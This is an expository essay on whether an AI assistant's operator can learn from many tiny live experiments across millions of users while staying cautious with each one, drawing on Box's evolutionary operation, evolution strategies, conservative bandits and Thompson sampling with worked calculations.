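# Whether Many Small Experiments Across Millions of Users Make Up for Caution in Each One

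## The claim that many small experiments add up

Suppose an AI assistant answers questions for millions of people, and its answers usually run to about 200 words. Its operator could have the assistant aim for 195 words in a random half of its conversations and 205 in the other half, and record which conversations ended with a satisfied user. Nobody reading a single answer would notice the five-word change. But if the longer answers satisfy users slightly more often, the difference should eventually show up across millions of conversations. The operator can then make 205 words the usual length and repeat the experiment from there.

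An AI system that keeps learning by trial after its release will sometimes try things that turn out worse than what it did before. When these trials affect real people, the operator has good reason to keep each one small. Some argue that this caution hardly slows learning, because a popular system runs so many trials that even tiny ones add up to a great deal of exploration.

### Learning by trial

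The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system improves by acting and receiving scores. A *policy* is the system's rule for what to do in each situation. A language model's policy is the probability it gives each possible next word, given the conversation so far. The *reward* is the score for an outcome, such as 1 for a thumbs-up and 0 for a thumbs-down. The *baseline* is the behaviour already in use (here, 200 words), whose performance the operator knows. A *perturbation* is a small random change to the baseline in one interaction.

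*Exploitation* means doing what currently looks best. *Exploration* means trying something else to learn whether it is better. An operator has to divide conversations between the two. If 200 words is the best length for an answer, every answer at 195 is slightly worse than it could have been. But if 220 is better, an operator who always uses 200 will never find out. Statisticians have developed rules for balancing the two, such as Thompson sampling, which chooses each option with the probability that it is the best one, given the evidence so far.

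A *copy* is one running instance of a deployed model, serving one user or task. A popular assistant runs as many copies at once, usually with the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves. The operator can therefore use what it learns from one copy's conversations to change all of them, though not immediately. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, from the governance research group Oxford AIGI, describes the usual arrangement, in which the model stays fixed while people use it and changes only at discrete updates. It contrasts this with continual learning, where the model's behaviour keeps shifting as new observations come in. An *update round* is one cycle of collecting feedback, changing the model and deploying it again. Under the usual arrangement, a million copies can gather a million results between two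 updates, but no copy changes its behaviour in response to any of them until the round ends.

### Why a live system is cautious with each person

A simulator makes trial and error much easier. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Dwarkesh Patel gives the example of a coding task in which a software project is missing one feature. The project is packed into a container, a sealed-off computing environment that engineers can duplicate exactly. A thousand agents each get a copy and attempt the task. Since every attempt starts from the same point, any difference in the results comes from what the agents did or from randomness in their choices. A failed attempt wastes some computing time, and the engineers then throw the container away.

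Patel contrasts this with starting a business, winning a court case or helping a candidate win an election. Nobody can rerun an election a thousand times with one speech changed. The result may take months or years, and by then conditions have changed. Researchers call such settings "reset-free" and "non-stationary", and Patel points out that learning in them is a known open problem.

Conversations with users fall somewhere between the container and the election. The operator can't return the same person to the same moment and give an answer ten words longer, but it can hold an enormous number of roughly similar conversations and assign the longer answer at random. The two groups then have about the same share of hurried readers and hard questions, so the remaining difference in average reward is the effect of length. Random assignment across many people thus partly substitutes for resetting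 a simulator. It is inefficient, though, because the differences between people and questions stay in the data as noise, which only a large number of trials averages out.

The other difference is who a bad trial harms. A bad answer in a container hurts nobody, but a live user may act on one, and the operator cannot take it back. That user bears the loss, while most of the benefit of the lesson goes to other people later. Some mistakes, such as those about a medicine or a contract, can do damage far out of proportion to anything the operator could learn from the trial. A user who gets a few strange answers may also stop using the system.

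Operators therefore have reason to practise *per-interaction caution*, which means limiting how far or how often a copy may depart from the baseline, or the expected loss from doing so. An operator might keep every answer within five words of the usual length, allow a longer departure in one conversation out of a hundred, or allow any departure whose expected loss in reward stays below some figure. These limits allow quite different amounts of learning.

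### The claim, premise by premise

The argument that scale makes up for this caution needs five premises:

1. *Each trial costs little.* Five words in 200 barely change what the user gets. But a trial can also be cheap because there is almost nothing in it, so the section on what each form of caution leaves to learn sets the cost of a trial against what it teaches.
2. *Trials are numerous.* Millions of copies run at the same time, and every conversation can be a trial. How much the operator gets out of them depends on how it spreads the options over the copies, which the section on Thompson sampling takes up.
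3. *The operator can pool the results.* A million conversations are worth a million observations only if each is separate evidence. An outage or a holiday affects all users at once, and one user's treatment can change another user's outcome. The section on shared conditions and interference reduces the user count accordingly.
4. *The pooled result applies to future users.* The length that scores best on average may suit neither the people who want one line nor the people who want a page. This premise comes under test in the section on users who differ.
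5. *Total harm stays small.* A small cost multiplied by millions of people is no longer obviously small, and an accident with odds of one in a million happens about once a day in a product with a million conversations a day. The section on rare and severe harms does that sum.

If all five hold, an operator can be careful with every person and still learn about as much as a bolder operator. Two further sections test the whole argument, first against products that already learn from live users and then as a basis for forecasts.

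The first two premises are easy to accept within their limits, but the third and fourth look weaker. Patel observes that the online learners companies have successfully shipped, such as the code-completion model in the programming tool Cursor, have all had to learn the same thing across millions of users. That is decent evidence that pooling works when a question has the same answer for everyone, but it is no evidence either way about questions whose answers differ between users. Patel presents this shared learning as a limitation because he wants models to learn how one particular organisation works, and a single organisation supplies too little data for today's methods.

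The conclusion is also broader than the premises, which concern only small changes rather than exploration in general. An operator could satisfy all five premises and learn only which small changes help. Whether a series of small steps would reach the same result as a bold trial is a separate question, which chemical engineers have faced since the 1950s.

### Box's evolutionary operation

In *Evolutionary Operation*, the statistician George Box (1957) argued that a shortage of technical specialists limited how fast factories could improve their processes. He proposed letting the plant's ordinary staff experiment during normal production. He held that a factory should generate "not only product, but also information on how the product can be improved".

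An ordinary designed experiment varies conditions such as temperature and pressure over a fairly wide range to find out how the yield responds. The textbook *Statistical Methods for Quality Improvement* notes in its chapter *Evolutionary Operation* that doing this on a working line will generally disrupt production. Box's method, evolutionary operation (EVOP), keeps the changes so small that output should stay within specification. With changes this small, a single run shows almost nothing, so the plant has to repeat the runs until the effect can be distinguished from the noise.

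Pryde (2001), in *Evolutionary Computation and Experimental Design*, a doctoral thesis in engineering, describes the procedure for two factors, pressure and temperature. The current settings are the centre of a small square. At each corner, each factor is slightly above or below its current value. Choosing the size of the square is difficult because the changes must be small enough not to disturb the process much but large enough to have an effect that someone can analyse.

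The plant then runs once at each of the five settings, in random order where the process allows. These five runs make up one cycle. After the second cycle, the staff have enough data to estimate how much the yield varies by itself, and so to test whether either factor matters. They calculate the effect of temperature by subtracting the average yield at the two cool corners from the average at the two hot ones. If the result is larger than the error limit, the phase is over; otherwise, they run another cycle.

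In Pryde's worked example the answer comes in the third cycle, after fifteen runs. The average yields by then are:

| | Lower temperature | Higher temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Lower pressure | 7.86 | 9.66 |
| Higher pressure | 8.60 | 10.18 |

The centre point averages 8.88. The hot corners average 9.92 and the cool ones 8.23, so the temperature effect is 1.69, which exceeds the error limit of 1.065. The pressure effect is only 0.63, which could easily be noise. A higher temperature therefore looks better, but the plant's operators still know very little about the effect of pressure.

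A committee of operators, process specialists and statisticians would then meet to choose the settings for the next phase, often moving the centre of the square to the best point so far. Pryde's rule of thumb is that at least two points of the new square should come from the old one, so that the process cannot jump to a much less profitable region. If every corner is worse than the centre, the plant has reached a local peak and the committee looks for other factors to vary. Box wanted people involved in these decisions. When later authors proposed a faster version that moved after every run by discarding the worst point, he objected that it was mechanical and left out the staff's comments.

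Repetition works here because averaging shrinks noise. After *n* cycles each side of the temperature comparison is an average of 2*n* runs. If single runs vary with a standard deviation of σ, the estimated effect has a standard error of σ/√*n*. Four times as many cycles halve the error. Roesler (2007), in *EVOPeration*, a column in a coatings trade magazine, illustrates this with an invented chemical plant. Its first cycle gives yields of 89, 87, 89, 88 and 90 per cent, from which nobody could conclude anything, and after five cycles the best setting is plain. (Roesler treats five cycles as the fixed length of a phase, whereas in Pryde's account a phase lasts until a factor proves significant.)

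Box held that his method, EVOP, could supplement but not replace "the more orthodox studies", meaning the experiments that specialists carry out separately from production. Roesler's example shows how the two work together, even if he made up the figures. A laboratory study using wide variations raises the yield of a product from 65 to 95 per cent. The plant copies the laboratory's settings but gets only about 87 per cent, because its equipment is different. Four phases of EVOP, a hundred runs in all, then shift the temperature by three degrees and the reaction time by ten minutes, and the yield settles at 96.6 per cent. The small changes recover the yield lost in the move to the plant, after the laboratory's large changes have found roughly the right settings.

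Pryde makes the same point when criticizing EVOP as a local search. EVOP improves a plant's settings through small changes, so it can miss better settings if reaching them means first passing through worse ones. More repetitions give a more precise estimate of how small changes to the current settings affect results, but they don't help EVOP get past the worse settings.

Sources disagree about how well the method did in practice. *Constraint back-offs for safe, sufficient excitation* (2015), a paper on optimising experiments under safety limits, credits EVOP with "great popularity in industry". Pryde found it underused outside the chemical industry. Her view is better supported, because she draws on a survey and several reviews, while the 2015 paper only makes a passing remark. Some of the reasons she reports no longer apply, such as the repeated hand calculations that put people off in 1957,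 which computers can now do. But another reason still applies. Managers did not want to disturb a working process if there was any chance of substandard product, and they saw even very small perturbations as a risk.

They were right that the original method came with no guarantee, since a small step from a setting close to a safety limit can still cross it. *Constraint back-offs for safe, sufficient excitation* proposes fixing this by keeping the centre far enough from every limit that all the perturbations around it are permissible too. This protects against crossing the limits that engineers have written down and can measure.

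In some ways an AI assistant suits EVOP better than a factory did. According to a 1974 review that Pryde summarises, EVOP best suits processes with high volume, factors that are easy to vary and quick recovery after a disturbance, and an assistant has all of these. An assistant can also run its trials at the same time, whereas a plant had to make one batch after another. According to the same review, EVOP also needs a clear definition of the response to maximise, and a thumbs-up is a much poorer measure than a percentage yield. Bender, Douglass and Kramer, in *Evolutionary Operations*, advise plants to study only one or two variables at a time, but a language model's behaviour can vary in more ways than anyone could list, and only a few of these, such as answer length, are numerical.

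### A running example

Answer length makes a convenient test case for the rest of the argument. Users score each conversation from 0 to 1, and the scores have a standard deviation of 0.5. That is as noisy as such a scale can be: it is what a thumbs-up or thumbs-down gives when half of the users are satisfied. The operator can move the length setting by an amount *x*, where *x* = 1 is a large change, here half as long again. Average quality then changes by

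0.02*x* − 0.05*x*²

The first term means that slightly longer answers are slightly better. The second means that the benefit soon runs out and that large changes in either direction do harm. The operator doesn't know either number and has to estimate both from the scores.

| Answer length | *x* | Change in average quality |
|---|---|---|
| 195 words | −0.05 | −0.001125 |
| 205 words | 0.05 | +0.000875 |
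| 220 words | 0.2 | +0.002 |
| 240 words | 0.4 | 0 |
| 300 words | 1 | −0.03 |

The best length is 220 words, which gives a gain of 0.002, or two more satisfied users in every thousand conversations. That is tiny for any one person, but in a product with ten million conversations it adds up to 20,000 more satisfied users a day.

Splitting conversations evenly between 195 and 205 words lowers average quality by 0.000125, or one fewer satisfied user per 8,000 conversations, so the first premise seems to hold here. But the operator has to detect a difference of 0.002 between the two lengths in scores that vary by 0.5, which makes the effect one 250th of the noise. In Pryde's plant, the error limit implies that single runs varied by about 0.9, so the temperature effect was nearly twice the noise, and fifteen runs were enough to find it.

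## Calculating what each form of caution leaves to learn

An operator can limit the size, frequency or total cost of its experiments, or forbid certain actions. Having millions of users makes up for some of these limits much better than for others.

### Small changes

Suppose the operator raises the length setting by *z* in a random half of *n* conversations and lowers it by *z* in the other half. In the running example, average quality then changes by 0.02*z* − 0.05*z*² in the first half and by −0.02*z* − 0.05*z*² in the second. Subtracting the second change from the first cancels the squared terms and leaves 0.04*z*. Dividing by 2*z*, the distance between the two settings, gives a *slope* of 0.02, which is the rate at which quality improves with length near the baseline.

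In practice the operator has only noisy averages. Each half contains *n*/2 scores with a standard deviation of 0.5, so its average has a variance of 0.25 ÷ (*n*/2), or 0.5/*n*. The difference between the two averages has twice that variance, 1/*n*, and so a standard deviation of 1/√*n*. Dividing by 2*z* as before gives

standard error of the slope = 0.5 / (*z*√*n*)

To find the cost, average the two halves instead of subtracting them. Now the slope terms cancel, and the average conversation loses 0.05*z*². The *curvature*, the rate at which the slope falls as answers get longer, is 0.1 here, so the loss is half the curvature times *z*². The operator could run any of these experiments:

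| Answer lengths | *z* | Conversations | Standard error of slope | Loss per conversation | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 199 or 201 words | 0.01 | 100,000,000 | 0.005 | 0.000005 | 500 |
| 195 or 205 words | 0.05 | 4,000,000 | 0.005 | 0.000125 | 500 |
| 100 or 300 words | 1 | 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 500 |

If the score is a thumbs-up, each experiment results in 500 fewer satisfied users. The totals agree because the precision and the total loss both depend on *nz*². For a slope with standard error *s*, the total loss is always the curvature times 0.25/(2*s*²), regardless of the number of users or the size of the change. A larger product can therefore use smaller changes (a theme of Wager and Xu's result, discussed in the section on shared conditions and interference), but this only spreads the same total loss over more people. One user in 20 loses out in the experiment with the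 largest change, and one in 200,000 in the experiment with the smallest.

For a single setting, the loss is trivial anyway. In a product with ten million daily conversations, the best length satisfies 20,000 more users a day, which makes up for 500 lost users in 36 minutes. Such a product needs ten days to run the one-word experiment and less than half a day to run the five-word one. On this question, scale does make up for caution.

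But the slope gives only the direction to move, and the operator also needs the curvature to know how far. To measure it, the operator can leave half of the conversations at 200 words and compare them with the average of the longer and shorter ones. The gap is half the curvature times *z*², and its standard error is 1/√*n*. Dividing by *z*²/2 gives the curvature, with a standard error of 2/(*z*²√*n*). With 10,000 conversations and changes of 100 words, that is 0.02, which is small enough to measure a curvature of 0.1. With 100 million conversations and changes of one word, it is 2, or twenty times the curvature itself. To match the bold experiment, the one-word version would need a trillion conversations. That would take our product about 270 years and leave 2.5 million fewer users satisfied, compared with 250 fewer in the bold version.

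The total loss is therefore the same for every size of change only when the goal is to measure the slope. An operator restricted to small changes has to work as Box's factories did, moving a little and then measuring the slope again. Each move has to wait for an update round. The slope also shrinks as the setting approaches the best one. At 210 words it is only 0.01, so the operator needs four times as many conversations to measure it with the same relative precision.

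### Many settings at once

An assistant could vary many things besides length. Suppose the operator varies *d* settings in every conversation, choosing the direction of each at random. Every conversation then tests every setting, so each slope has nearly the same standard error as before. But the losses from the settings add up. If each setting has a curvature of 0.1, the total loss for equally precise slopes is 500*d*.

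With a thousand settings, the loss comes to 500,000 satisfied users. If all the settings have a slope like that of answer length, the gains add up too and still easily outweigh the loss. If only one of them does, the operator gains just 20,000 satisfied users a day and needs 25 days to break even. With a million settings, breaking even takes 68 years. With that many settings, chance alone would also produce false leads that look stronger than the real effect. A cap on the loss in each conversation slows learning further, because the operator must shrink every change by a factor of √*d* to stay under the cap and then needs *d* times as many conversations.

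This calculation is consistent with results from zeroth-order optimisation, the study of how to improve something using only its score, without seeing which adjustments would raise that score. Duchi, Jordan and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization*, proved that learning from random perturbations can leave an error up to √*d* times as large as learning from the slopes themselves, and that no method limited to scores can do much better. Since errors shrink with the square root of the number of trials, making up for a factor of √*d* takes *d* times as many trials. *Near-Optimal Lower Bounds for Randomized Algorithms in Exact Value Zeroth-Order Convex Optimization* (2026) explains the intuition that a score is only one number, whereas the slopes are *d* numbers.

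The guarantee from Duchi and colleagues also relies on pairs of scores, which a laboratory can get by running two versions on the same problem. Live use doesn't provide these pairs because each user gets only one answer.

### How few settings seem to matter in language models

*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) improved a language model by randomly perturbing its billions of weights, which the calculation above implies nobody should be able to do. It used only 30 perturbed versions at a time, whereas earlier work had used 10,000 or more on models with a few million weights or fewer.

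An *evolution strategy* starts from a parent model and makes offspring by adding random noise to all its weights. It scores each offspring on a task and standardises the scores, so that above-average scores become positive and below-average ones negative. Then it averages the noise patterns, weighted by these standardised scores, and adds a fraction of the result to the parent. Qiu and colleagues tested this on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers into a target. A model with three billion weights rose from 10.0 to 60.5 per cent accuracy, while their best conventional reinforcement learning run reached 32.5 per cent.

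Thirty trials can be enough if a small set of directions with high curvature accounts for most of the improvement, as Liang, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning*. A direction here is a change to many weights at once, in fixed proportions. The model's performance is nearly flat in the other directions, so moving along them does little good or harm. The idea goes back at least to Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), who found in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* that adjusting a small number of combined settings can work as well as adjusting every weight. In a more extreme case, Morris and colleagues taught a model mathematical reasoning by updating 13 parameters, according to *Neural Thickets* (2026).

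This changes the total loss a great deal, because the loss depends on the sum of the curvatures, and flat directions add nothing to that sum. If 30 directions had a curvature of 0.1 and the rest were flat, measuring the slopes precisely in all 30 would leave 15,000 fewer users satisfied, however many billions of weights the model had. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) calculates that its method moves a seven-billion-weight model about 15,000 units in irrelevant directions for every unit in the useful direction, but the model still improves.

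Larger models may even be easier to perturb. *Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026), a summary from Cognizant, whose laboratory did much of this work, reports that larger models have fewer directions that matter. That fits a result in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026). On school mathematics problems, a model with half a billion weights got worse in later training with 8 or 16 offspring but kept improving with 32 or 64. The choice among 16, 32 and 64 mattered much less for models three and six times as large.

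*Hyper-ES* (2026), by contrast, calls the direct method ineffective and unstable at this scale. It argues that in a space with billions of dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any useful one, and no realistic population changes that. It proposes searching instead in a small space built from directions already known to improve the model. The geometry is right, but "ineffective" is hard to reconcile with the Countdown results. The paper overlooks how little harm the useless part of each step does when most directions are flat. Both sides agree that the search can succeed only if few directions matter.

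I would not carry these numbers straight over to a live assistant, though.

The researchers used puzzles with checkable answers and could score every offspring on the same problems. A thumbs-up is a vaguer target, and nobody has shown that it depends on equally few directions.

### When trials are too small to show anything

The same experiments show what happens when the changes are too small. Dailey and colleagues trained a seven-billion-weight model on small Sudoku puzzles, scoring 30 offspring on 800 puzzles at each of 500 steps. Partway through, every offspring was worse than its parent, yet the parent kept improving because some offspring were worse than others, and those differences still showed which directions were better.

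Shrinking the perturbations to a tenth or a quarter of their size let some offspring beat the parent, but the model improved much less. Its accuracy changes irregularly when its weights change even slightly, and this noise obscured the real differences between small perturbations. A careful operator who saw a few improved versions in each batch might think the experiment was going well, even though most of those improvements were noise.

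Dailey and colleagues derive the size that teaches most. If *s* is the noise in one version's score and *Q* is the sum of the squared curvatures, the best size is

(2*s*²/*Q*)^¼

For answer length, *Q* is 0.01. If each version serves 800 conversations, *s*² is 0.25/800 and the best size is 0.5, or 50 words. Because of the fourth root, the best size shrinks so slowly with more data that each version would have to serve five billion conversations before it fell to one word. The formula ignores harm, since a bad offspring in a laboratory wastes only computing time. It therefore shows how far a limit on size can keep an operator from the size at which it would learn the most.

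At the best size, the average offspring scores *s*√(*r*/2) below its parent, where *s* is the noise and *r* is the effective number of curved directions (ten, if ten directions curve equally and the rest are flat). When *r* is 200, the shortfall is ten times the noise. In a live product, nearly everyone in the most informative experiment would get a worse assistant than before.

Adding more copies also has limited benefit. In the Sudoku experiment, the gain per step stopped growing at about 30 offspring. The run took 12 million scored answers, which a product with ten million conversations a day could collect in little more than a day. But it also took 500 sequential steps, and a live product would need a round of updates for each.

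Coarse scores cause a further difficulty. Cho and Han (2026), in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, studied pairs of models with opposite perturbations, scored right or wrong on the same questions. If both models get the same number right, the pair teaches nothing. They estimate the probability of a tie as

1/√(4π*B* *p*(1 − *p*)(1 − ρ))

where *B* is the number of questions, *p* the share that the model gets right and ρ the correlation between the two models' results. Across 12 combinations of model and batch size, the formula missed the measured rate by 0.02 on average. A seven-billion-weight model tied in about half of the comparisons with four questions and in 13 per cent with 32.

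Smaller perturbations make the two models more alike and push ρ towards 1. If a model gets half of the questions right and ρ is 0.99, the pair disagrees on one question in 200 and ties in more than nine out of ten batches of 16. (The formula fails at this extreme, giving a probability above 1.) Large batches solve the problem of ties. Randomly assigning live users to the two versions also avoids most ties, because each version serves different people, but the differences between those people add noise.

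### Rare trials

An operator that limits how often it runs trials can allow each trial to be large. If it allows a trial in a share *p* of *n* conversations, it gets *np* trials. The next step is to calculate how many it needs.

Suppose the new option differs from the baseline by Δ. The operator knows the baseline's average almost exactly from millions of ordinary conversations, so the uncertainty comes from the *m* trials, whose average has a standard error of 0.5/√*m*. By the usual convention, a difference counts as real if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which chance alone produces one time in 20. For a real difference to pass that bar 80 per cent of the time, it has to lie another 0.84 standard errors above it. So Δ must equal 2.8 × 0.5/√*m*, which gives

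*m* = 1.96/Δ², or roughly 2/Δ²

Answers of 300 words are worse than the baseline by 0.03, and about 2,200 trials are enough to show it. The best length, 220 words, is better by only 0.002, and showing that takes 490,000 trials. If we allow a trial in one out of every 10,000 of our product's conversations, we get a thousand trials a day. At that rate, we can rule out 300 words in a little over two days, but need 490 days to confirm that 220 is an improvement. If we allow a trial in one conversation out of a hundred, confirming the improvement takes five days.

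Scale makes up for this kind of caution directly. A product with a thousand times as many users can run trials a thousand times less often per user and learn just as fast. It can also learn about settings far from the current one, which small changes reveal little about. But the trials have to be divided among all the options the operator wants to test. If there are a hundred options, a thousand trials a day give each option only ten, and ruling out an option as bad as 300 words takes seven months.

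Limiting how often a trial runs doesn't reduce the risk to each person who gets it. The 2,200 people with 300-word answers lose 0.03 each whether the operator takes an hour or a year to find them. That loss is tolerable when the problem is an overlong answer. If the trial tests a new way of answering questions about medicines, limiting its frequency protects most people but leaves the few who get it with the full risk.

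### A loss budget

A third kind of operator cares about the total loss and leaves the size and frequency of trials open. Researchers study this case as a *bandit* problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options and sees the reward only of the one it chose. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company that wants to improve its web page but cannot afford to fall more than 10 per cent below its current revenue at any time. If μ₀ is the baseline's average reward, the expected rewards of the options chosen in the first *t* rounds must add up to at least

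(1 − α)μ₀*t*

for every *t*. The company has α = 0.1, and a smaller α means more caution.

With α = 0.001, a baseline reward of 0.5 and 100 million conversations, the permitted loss is 0.001 × 0.5 × 100 million, or 50,000. If every trial might lose the full 0.5, this allows 100,000 trials, or one in every thousand conversations. If each trial loses only 0.03, as 300-word answers do, it allows about 1.7 million. But the operator doesn't know the losses in advance, so it has to start by assuming they are large.

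The algorithm by Wu and colleagues handles this by keeping an account. It builds on a standard method called UCB (upper confidence bound), which gives each option a range of plausible average rewards and picks the option whose range reaches highest. In every round the algorithm works as follows:

1. It finds the option that UCB would choose.
2. It adds up the rewards so far, counting each untested or little-tested option at the low end of its range, and includes the proposed choice in the same way.
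3. If this pessimistic total still meets the constraint, it makes the choice.
4. Otherwise it uses the baseline, which earns a little more than the constraint demands and so builds up the account.

The price of this caution is surprisingly low. *Regret* is the total reward lost by not having used the best option from the start. With *K* alternatives to the baseline, Wu and colleagues prove that the regret is at most of the order of

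√(*nKL*) + *KL*/(αμ₀)

where *L* grows only very slowly with *n*. The first term is the price of learning without any constraint. The constraint adds the second, which barely grows with the number of conversations. A naive algorithm that first saves up a large enough budget and then explores pays much more, because the constraint multiplies its whole regret. They also prove that no algorithm can beat the larger of √(*Kn*) and *K*/(αμ₀), apart from constant factors, so theirs is close to the best possible.

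If we leave out *L* and the constants, the loss from ordinary learning with ten alternatives and 100 million conversations is about 32,000. A constraint with α = 0.001 adds 20,000, while one with α = 0.0001 adds 200,000, which is most of the total. The constraint adds as much loss as ordinary learning when α is about 0.0006, and this break-even value falls with the square root of *n*. A product with a hundred times as many users can therefore use a constraint ten times as strict before the constraint adds more loss than ordinary learning does.

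All this assumes that the budget is a percentage. Wu and colleagues note that if α shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, the exploration budget stays constant and the problem becomes "trivially hard". This would happen if an operator decided that experiments may lose at most 500 satisfied users in total, however popular the product. Ten times as many users would then not allow any extra trials. Much of the apparent benefit of scale under a budget comes from letting the total loss grow with the number of users.

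Later work has mostly reduced the waste. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits*, compared the algorithm with a hypothetical version that is given its exact remaining budget. That version did almost as well as unconstrained UCB, so most of the loss in practice came from estimating the budget too pessimistically. Their own algorithm estimates past rewards more tightly. When the option UCB would choose is too risky, it also looks for another promising option that is safe instead of falling back on the baseline. In simulations with ten options and α = 0.05, this more than halved the regret, even in the least favourable of 70 test problems. Cheng (2026), in *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines*, removes another source of waste by directly estimating the difference between the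 new option's reward and the baseline's. When the baseline's reward is uncertain too, separate pessimistic estimates of the two can count the same uncertainty twice.

Garcelon and colleagues also let the operator check the constraint only at intervals, as a manager might check revenue every few days. The algorithm can then fall below the required level for a while, as long as it recovers before the next check. If the intervals are long enough, the constraint no longer adds to their regret bound. This is consistent with Wu and colleagues' finding that checking only at the very end does not improve the worst-case guarantee. The interval has to grow roughly as 1/α², and over that many conversations ordinary learning already adds more regret than the constraint does. Between checks, users may get service far below the level the constraint requires.

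How much an operator can learn also depends on whether it counts expected or actual losses. *SHPRR* (2026) studies a budget that rises or falls with the actual result of each trial. With thumbs-up scores and a baseline of 0.5, a satisfied user adds 0.5 to the budget and a dissatisfied user subtracts 0.5. An operator that starts with a budget of 10 and tries an option exactly as good as the baseline then has about an even chance of running out within a thousand trials.

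*Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (Moradipari, Thrampoulidis and Alizadeh, 2020) sets a stricter rule. In every round, the chosen action must have an expected reward of at least 1 − α times the baseline's, so good rounds cannot offset bad ones. Each action is described by a list of numbers, and its reward is assumed to be a weighted sum of them, with unknown weights. When the algorithm cannot yet identify an action as both safe and informative, it mixes the baseline with a small random action, in the proportions 1 − ρ and ρ. Setting ρ in proportion to α keeps the mixture's expected reward at or above the required minimum.

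This is Box's small perturbation with a guarantee added. The number of times the algorithm needs these mixtures grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so they make up a negligible share of a long run. But the bound on that number also grows as 1/α⁴, so halving α multiplies it by 16. As in the calculation for small changes, each trial provides very little information when caution is strict.

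Even this rule protects only an average when many copies share it. *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2025) models a network of agents that get different rewards for the same action, and calls an action safe if its average reward across all agents is high enough. An action can pass that test in every round while giving the same few agents low rewards.

### When a trial has lasting effects

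Bandit models assume that an action in one round doesn't affect the next. When an assistant works on someone's files for an hour, though, one action changes what it can do next. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an action can be harmless in itself but lead to a state from which recovery is difficult. Going back to the baseline doesn't necessarily help. If the assistant has reorganised a project badly, its usual behaviour may do worse than it would have done in the old arrangement.

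Their algorithm therefore evaluates a whole policy, over the period it may run, before trying it. They tested it on a simulated warehouse whose manager decides each month how much to order. The baseline earned an average of 0.565 per month and the best policy 0.603. Over 70,000 simulated months, the cautious algorithm never broke the constraint, while an unconstrained one often did early on. The cautious algorithm started with a long stretch of using the baseline, then mixed in new policies and eventually learned as well as the unconstrained one.

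The number of steps spent following the baseline can grow with the square root of the total number of steps, whereas for bandits it stays nearly constant. The guarantee also assumes that the system can get from any state to any other under every policy, so that no mistake is permanent. A warehouse that orders too much can recover by selling the extra stock, but deleting a file that has no backup violates the assumption, however many careful copies of the system are running.

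### Forbidden actions

If the operator forbids an action, the share of conversations that include it is zero, so the number of trials is zero at any scale. A limit on the size of changes also rules out every larger change. An operator that keeps answers within five words of 200, for example, has in effect banned answers of 300 words. Bans can also arise by accident. If a model gives some unusual reply with a probability of one in a hundred billion, the reply will appear about once in 27 years in a product with ten million conversations a day.

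An operator can infer the effect of a forbidden action from similar ones, but the inference is only as good as the assumption about how their effects are related. In the model used by Moradipari and colleagues, the reward is a weighted sum, so small changes around the baseline eventually reveal all the weights, and with them the reward of every action, including those that nobody has tried. In the running example, 100 million one-word trials give a slope of 0.02 with a standard error of 0.005. If the operator assumes a straight line, it predicts that 300-word answers will raise quality by 0.02, four standard errors above zero, but they actually lower it by 0.03. Allowing for curvature avoids this mistake, but the prediction then has a standard error of about 1, as wide as the whole scale.

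Old data have the same gap. Statisticians can estimate how a new policy would perform by reweighting the recorded results of an old one. If the new policy would take an action five times as often, each recorded instance counts five times. If the old policy never took an action, reweighting cannot estimate that action's results. Garcelon and colleagues note that learning from a baseline's records therefore often requires a baseline that already explores. Some guarantees for live learning also require this. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026) describes a 2025 result by Müller and colleagues in which the expected loss against the baseline stays constant however long the learning goes on, provided the baseline takes every action with some positive probability.

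Simulators can do better, because a simulated user can receive any answer without harm. If an operator bans an action only because it might harm real people, a simulator is the natural place to test it. More simulated trials make the result more precise without making the simulator more accurate. If simulated users rate long answers 0.05 too highly, a billion trials can yield a very precise estimate that 300-word answers are 0.02 better when they are really 0.03 worse. In Roesler's invented factory, the staff discovered a gap like this only when they ran the laboratory's settings in the plant. An operator can compare simulated users with real ones at 195 and 205 words, but a simulator that is accurate at those lengths may still be wrong about 300.

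## Dividing trials among copies with Thompson sampling

Once an operator has decided how much to experiment, it has to choose which users get which option. Thompson sampling gives each option a share of users equal to the probability that it is the best one, so promising options get many trials and poor ones soon get almost none.

### The rule for yes-or-no scores

Suppose users give a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, and each option satisfies some unknown share of them. A *Beta distribution* describes what the operator knows about that share. It has two parameters, α and β, and Beta(1, 1) treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. For each user, the algorithm works as follows:

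1. It draws a random value from each option's distribution.
2. It gives the user the option with the highest draw.
3. It adds 1 to that option's α after a thumbs-up, or 1 to its β after a thumbs-down.

Say the baseline satisfies half of its users, which the operator knows from millions of conversations, and a new option really satisfies only 40 per cent. The next user gets the new option if its draw exceeds 0.5. The results might look like this:

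| Trials of the new option | Satisfied users | Distribution | Chance that the next user gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Beta(1, 1) | 50% |
| 10 | 7 | Beta(8, 4) | 89% |
| 100 | 40 | Beta(41, 61) | 2% |
| 200 | 80 | Beta(81, 121) | 0.2% |

A lucky start makes the new option look best, so most users get it for a while. By the 200th trial, only about one user in 400 gets it.

Thompson sampling makes trials rare without making each one smaller. If 300-word answers have a 2 per cent chance of being best, one user in 50 gets all 300 words and bears the full risk, as with any method that only limits how often a trial is run.

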